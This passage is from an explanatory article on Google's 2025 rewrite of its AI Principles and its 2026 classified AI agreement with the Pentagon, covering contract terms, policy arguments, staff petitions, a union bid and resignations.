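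The evidence for the broad permission is stronger. Axios had a separate source for "all lawful use". On 1 May the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced that Google and seven other companies would put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, mentions no restrictions. In July, US Senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress almost no details, and asked it for the full contract language and any safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

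A lawsuit later made some of the paperwork public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. OpenAI's amendment for classified work has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released Google documents contain no such section, but its absence is weak evidence about Google's final terms, because the government had not yet handed over the equivalent Google amendment.

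### What the 2018 text would have required of the classified deal

The old weapons item would probably not have stopped the agreement, because people use Gemini to write, summarise and program, and its principal purpose is not to cause injury. A critic could cite the word "implementation" to argue that a copy of Gemini set up to select targets is a technology for facilitating injury. Google could answer that it supplied a model and that the Pentagon designed and deployed the targeting system.

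The surveillance item would have been a more serious obstacle because it had no "principal purpose" qualifier and was not limited to domestic surveillance. In 2022, Google set four conditions for acceptable surveillance. A contract for any lawful purpose secures only legality, and leaves out other conditions such as proportionality. Warren notes that the department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. An AI system that profiled people from such data might be lawful but disproportionate. To keep to its 2018 text, Google would probably have needed a binding term on surveillance, or enough knowledge of the Pentagon's uses to refuse some of them.

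Limiting use to lawful purposes partly meets the old requirement on international law and human rights, but the department decides what is lawful. Warren writes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The department's own directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The contract's phrase about appropriate human oversight is so similar that it may add little to the directive, which the department can rewrite.

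The 2018 text therefore left room for a deal of this kind, though perhaps not on these terms. In practice, Google was more cautious at the time. It left the JEDI competition in 2018 partly because, it said, it could not be assured that the work would fit its principles. In 2026 it signed despite knowing even less about the customer's uses.

Under the current principles, Google must have judged that the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks. According to EconoTimes, Google told the BBC in October that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI Principles. That does not show how it weighed the benefits and risks of this contract. Turner doubts that Google could weigh them properly, since it cannot know which lawful purposes Gemini will serve.

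The objection is strong but slightly too broad, because every supplier of a general-purpose product has to estimate risks across uses it cannot observe. Google could reasonably count the benefits of better logistics or cyber defence. It could also argue that the Pentagon would get similar models from Google's competitors anyway, which was a relevant factor in the 2018 text too. But a few rare uses, such as choosing targets, could account for most of the harm. Google gave up the right to veto those uses, and an average over all uses is a poor guide to their risks.

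### The drone-swarm challenge

Two months before it signed the classified deal, Google left a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. The software would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into digital instructions for the drones. Google was among the successful entrants, along with xAI, Palantir and OpenAI. On 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting its proposal, Google told the government that it would not continue.

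Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) made the withdrawal public on 28 April, the day after Google signed the classified agreement. Bloomberg had seen records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson also said the company wanted to concentrate on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

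These explanations can all be true. An ethics review came before the decision but may not have caused it, and Google has not said publicly that it left on ethical grounds. Turner, who is otherwise very critical of the company, takes the episode as a sign that its ethics review can sometimes stop a project.

If the drones were to carry weapons, the 2018 item on weapons would very likely have excluded the work, because software that steers armed drones towards people directly facilitates injury, and Google would have been designing it for that purpose. If the swarm was mainly for reconnaissance, Google could have argued, as it could have about Maven, that injury was not the principal purpose. If the swarm was for both, reviewers would have had to decide which purpose was the principal one.

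The 2018 text would thus have led to refusal in the armed case, and Google reached the same result without it. But a fixed rule against such weapons would have given reviewers a reason to stop the proposal before Google submitted it, without estimating its benefits. Under the benefit-risk test, the answer depends on who weighs the benefits and risks and how much the company wants the work, so a later review could approve a similar project without breaking any published principle.

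### Custom work and general-purpose models

Both decisions fit the distinction between custom and general-purpose work. Voice control for drone swarms would have been a specific military product. The classified agreement, as The Next Web describes it, provides access to Gemini through an API and involves no custom model development. Google has not given this as its reason, but the launch post gives reviewers a basis for treating the two projects differently.

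The contracts that The Intercept obtained make the distinction less clear. Under the July 2025 agreement, which Google later amended, Google was to build prototypes for the armed forces. Wording shared by all four companies' contracts describes the "iterative refinement" of their models for areas including intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics and to lead seminars on responsible AI. The original contract covered considerably more than the sale of a finished product, although its wording does not establish what Google built or whether it changed Gemini for any military task.

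General-purpose models can also now do work that once required a specially built system. In 2017 the Pentagon hired Google to develop software for Project Maven. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, military personnel were using ChatGPT and Grok by September 2026 on Palantir's Maven system, the programme's successor (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not name Gemini among the models in use there, but if the Pentagon added it, Google might not have to build anything new.

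## How critics, supporters and staff judged the change

Human rights groups, a trade union leader and former Google managers criticised the new AI Principles within days of their publication in February 2025. The largest staff protests came more than a year later, when Google was negotiating its classified agreement with the Pentagon and critics could examine how the new rule applied to a real contract.

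### Pledges and law

Human Rights Watch argued in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* that voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law, since Google had just shown how suddenly a company can abandon them. It added that, although it was unclear how closely Google had followed the old principles, employees had at least been able to cite them when objecting to a project.

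DeepMind employees cited the old principles in their 2024 letter without success, so the principles gave staff little power. But staff could use them to argue that a project broke a published rule. Under the revised principles' benefit-risk test, they can only argue that management misjudged the project, which is harder to show without the information management had.

Human Rights Watch slightly overstates the loss by writing that Google had promised not to develop AI "for use in weapons", without the qualifiers in the 2018 item.

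Former Google staff who had applied the principles gave different accounts of them. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who spent five years implementing them at Google Cloud, wrote that "the last bastion is gone" and that Google had "really stood alone" in stating so clearly what it would build, according to VentureBeat's *Google drops AI weapons ban*. DevX reports that other former reviewers said colleagues interpreted the principles in different ways and senior managers pressed them to put business first.

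Law would be a firmer basis than either version of the principles, but few laws cover military AI so far. The EU's AI Act heavily restricts surveillance and bans some uses of live facial recognition in public places, but it excludes military applications (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*, 2025). In the US, Axios reported in April 2026 that Congress had stalled on the subject, and warned that without new laws, Pentagon contracts could remain open to loopholes. Amnesty International urged Google to reverse the change and governments to pass binding rules.

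### The human rights wording

The NYU Stern centre mainly criticised Google's new promise of oversight and due diligence on human rights, calling the reference to human rights "almost meaningless" compared with the old prohibition. Most of its examples concerned surveillance, such as China's use of facial recognition to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang and Russia's use of it to find and arrest protesters. It also doubted that current AI models were reliable enough to tell civilians from combatants. The centre understood why Google wanted to stay competitive, but asked it to justify the change and describe its safeguards in detail.

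In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the US privacy group EPIC also objected to vague language. US Senator Markey's *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* asked the company to describe in detail how it would uphold the promise.

Hassabis gave the company's best answer in interviews. He said Google still had to respect international law and human rights, and that "that's all still in there". The principles do still mention both, but the centre was objecting to what Google promises to do about them. "Almost meaningless" is a little harsh, because outsiders can use the promise to ask what due diligence Google did before signing a contract. Google has not answered that question in its public statements on the Pentagon agreement.

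### The case for the change

Hassabis defended the rewrite about a week after it appeared, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that Google's values and intent were the same but that the world had changed. Capable language models, including Chinese and open-source ones, were now widely available, he said, and Western democratic values were "under threat". He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons but noted that some countries were building them.

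Demis Hassabis went further in April 2025, when Perrigo (2025) asked him in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* whether he had compromised on the promise he obtained when Google bought DeepMind. "Nothing's changed about our principles," Hassabis replied. He said the fundamental rule had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He argued that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted any more, so Google needed to work with governments.

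If armed forces can get good models from many suppliers, Google's choice to help or refuse would make little difference to democracies. Hassabis addressed this by distinguishing general technology, which he regarded as a commodity, from bespoke work. Google planned to do bespoke work in areas where it was the best in the world, and he named cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help.

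This is a reasonable case for working with governments, but like the launch post, it does not explain why Google deleted the exclusion list. The old text already allowed cyber defence and defence against biological attacks.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain AI team, defended the change more directly. He told a conference for military veterans who start companies that he was "very glad" Google had changed its stance, according to Kowatek's *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*, a repost of a TechCrunch story. His education company, DeepLearning.AI, argued in *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* that democracies have a right to defend themselves, that their citizens have a responsibility to support those who risk their lives to protect them, and that refusing to engage with military AI does not make its risks disappear.

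The history of Project Maven partly supports this. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* notes that Palantir and other contractors took over the work after Google left, so Google's refusal did not end the programme. But a company that accepts the duty to help can still choose which uses to supply.

In an April 2025 interview quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, said he was "very disappointed." He speculated that Google feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, but said he had no inside information.

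### Turner's argument and contract proposal

Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, argued that Google's benefit-risk test was not a principle. He said people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. No one can violate a rule that leaves each decision until the case arises.

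This argument is most persuasive when the people deciding have a strong interest in the result. Google had such an interest when it weighed the Pentagon's offer, because it wanted to please the government and protect its market.

Hassabis had answered a similar argument in remarks to his biographer, which Turner quotes. He thought it unrealistic to set bright lines years in advance, because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He also expected a governance board to fail "when it came to the crunch". After failing to get a separate structure for DeepMind, he had decided to build trust within Google and take part in decisions when a safety question came up.

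Turner replied that a person taking part in decisions faces the same pressure as a board at critical moments, but with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. He asked what Hassabis's participation had achieved, since the classified agreement contained no binding limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Turner acknowledged that Hassabis might have prevented something worse, which outsiders cannot check.

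Hassabis was right that old lines can end up in the wrong place, as the 2018 weapons item did once general models could help choose targets. But this is a reason to redraw the line, which is what Turner tried to do in a 25-page proposal he wrote before Google signed. It had two main rules:

- Google's AI would not go into systems that select and engage targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. A neutral auditor would verify compliance. Defences against incoming munitions, logistics and research would remain open to Google.
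- Google's AI would not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already specific subjects of an investigation. This would protect people of every nationality, with stronger protection for those in the US.

Turner also objected that Google cannot weigh benefits against risks when it does not know how its AI will be used. He proposed that if the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use", Google should ask for the legal memoranda behind the intended uses and decline any uses that broke its rules. A seven-person body of senior staff would review contracts. It could only advise, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose any case in which Google overruled it.

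Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April 2026. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who said an answer would take months. Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon before he received an answer.

The proposal had two weaknesses. Turner conceded that the Pentagon would have rejected it, though he thought Google could then have walked away and perhaps formed a coalition with other companies if it had shown independence sooner. Anthropic's treatment suggests that walking away could have been expensive. The proposal also depended on one person, Google's chief scientist, who would appoint the review body. Jeff Dean, who held that post, did not take up the idea of leading the body and left the company in August.

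Turner later reached a conclusion similar to that of Human Rights Watch. He wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that society cannot rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm. He called for binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation.

### Consultation and internal review

Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, objected in February 2025 that Google had acted "without input from its employees or the broader public". Google had also chosen the wording itself in 2018, but that text met a demand from thousands of employees. The new text removed part of what they had won.

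At a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026, employees asked how partnerships with the Pentagon and the robotics company Boston Dynamics fitted the AI policies. Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, replied that Google had a "robust process" for checking uses, including protections for safety, responsibility and privacy, according to Telecom Live's *Google sent ‘clear message’ to employees worried about Pentagon deals*. He said that Google was "leaning more" into national security work and that the "north star" was whether benefits substantially exceeded risks. Hassabis added that it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments", according to Claw Times, which cites Business Insider's account of a recording.

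Google withdrew from the drone-swarm challenge the following month after an internal ethics review, which gives some support to Lue's account. However, his account gave employees no way to see how the process reached a decision, and the next major decision surprised them. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly assured staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands.

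Google made no internal announcement when it signed the agreement on 27 April. Turner learned of it at 11:45 pm from a Signal group. The closest thing to an announcement was a note in the middle of a routine newsletter, in which Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, supported a "consensus" on the lawful use of AI.

Walker defended the policy in a memo the next day. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" but did not directly confirm the contract, according to Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026). The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026) quotes his argument that continued engagement with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies".

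A company cannot hold a staff vote on a classified negotiation. But secrecy about military operations does not explain why Google could not tell its employees that it had signed the agreement, especially as the Pentagon announced it four days later.

### Petitions, letters and a union bid

The rewrite alarmed employees when it appeared, according to Tech.co's *Google Goes Back on Promise to Not Use AI in Weapons*. They organised on a larger scale a year later. As the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions, Turner posted messages in a DeepMind discussion channel and privately contacted colleagues who had reacted to them with a heart. He organised this way because he understood that Google disapproved of organising in large internal channels.

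His petition asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Turner counts about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division, while Transformer reported more than 100. The surveillance demand covered only Americans. Many signatories also objected to warrantless surveillance of people elsewhere, but the organisers left this out to improve their chances. Turner later regretted giving up the wider demand before negotiations had begun.

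In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that the signatures reminded some officials of Google's withdrawal from Maven and added to their doubts about relying on the company. The staff campaign may therefore have worried the Pentagon more than it influenced Google's leadership.

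A broader letter reached chief executive Sundar Pichai on 27 April, the day Google signed. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, asked him to refuse all classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Turner thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong limit, but he signed because he preferred it to no limit.

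In May, DeepMind workers in the UK asked Google to recognise two unions. They wanted Google to restore the 2018 commitments on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% backed the bid, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Recognition would have covered around 1,000 people, and Google pointed out that staff in general had not voted.

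These numbers don't measure what most employees think, because people choose whether to sign a letter or join a union. Those who didn't may agree but fear for their jobs, may support the contract, or may not know about it. One DeepMind researcher said that the letter to Pichai eventually had about a thousand signatures, but that many staff were still unaware of the deal (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

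Staff had less leverage than in 2018, according to the same article. Layoffs and cost-cutting had made jobs less secure, and Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, according to Laura Nolan, who resigned over that project. Google had also fired more than two dozen employees who protested against its Israeli government contract in 2024, Transformer notes. In 2018 Google could drop one contract and carry on, but by 2026 most of its competitors had accepted similar terms, and it could cite the legal and business risks of refusing.

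### Resignations

Turner left on 9 June 2026 without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, also resigned that month, saying he was a pacifist who would not work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026). When Turner published his essay, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the deal.

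Dean announced his departure on 5 August, the day Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman of DeepMind. Turner had hoped Dean would threaten to resign before the contract was signed, since Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. But Turner acknowledges that no public evidence ties Dean's departure to the contract. Dean said that leaving a public company would give him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) lists delayed models and earlier departures among DeepMind's troubles, alongside the dispute over defence contracts.

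Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) cites a BBC report of 21 October that several DeepMind workers had resigned over military contracts or were about to leave. One was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that she had stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday.

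Liguori also objected to Google's work for Israel and to the race to develop general-purpose AI. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she described her own project as "building the nice face of the devil". Restoring the 2018 text would not have satisfied her or Mayrhofer, because that text allowed Google to work with armed forces. Turner would have accepted some military contracts with binding limits.

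Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned the same month, told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate for military and classified work. Google replied that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation, but Liguori said employees feared for their careers if they spoke out. These remarks appear in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC report. Liguori spoke despite contractual restrictions on criticising Google, and Breese credits her with helping to force a reversal on gagging former staff.
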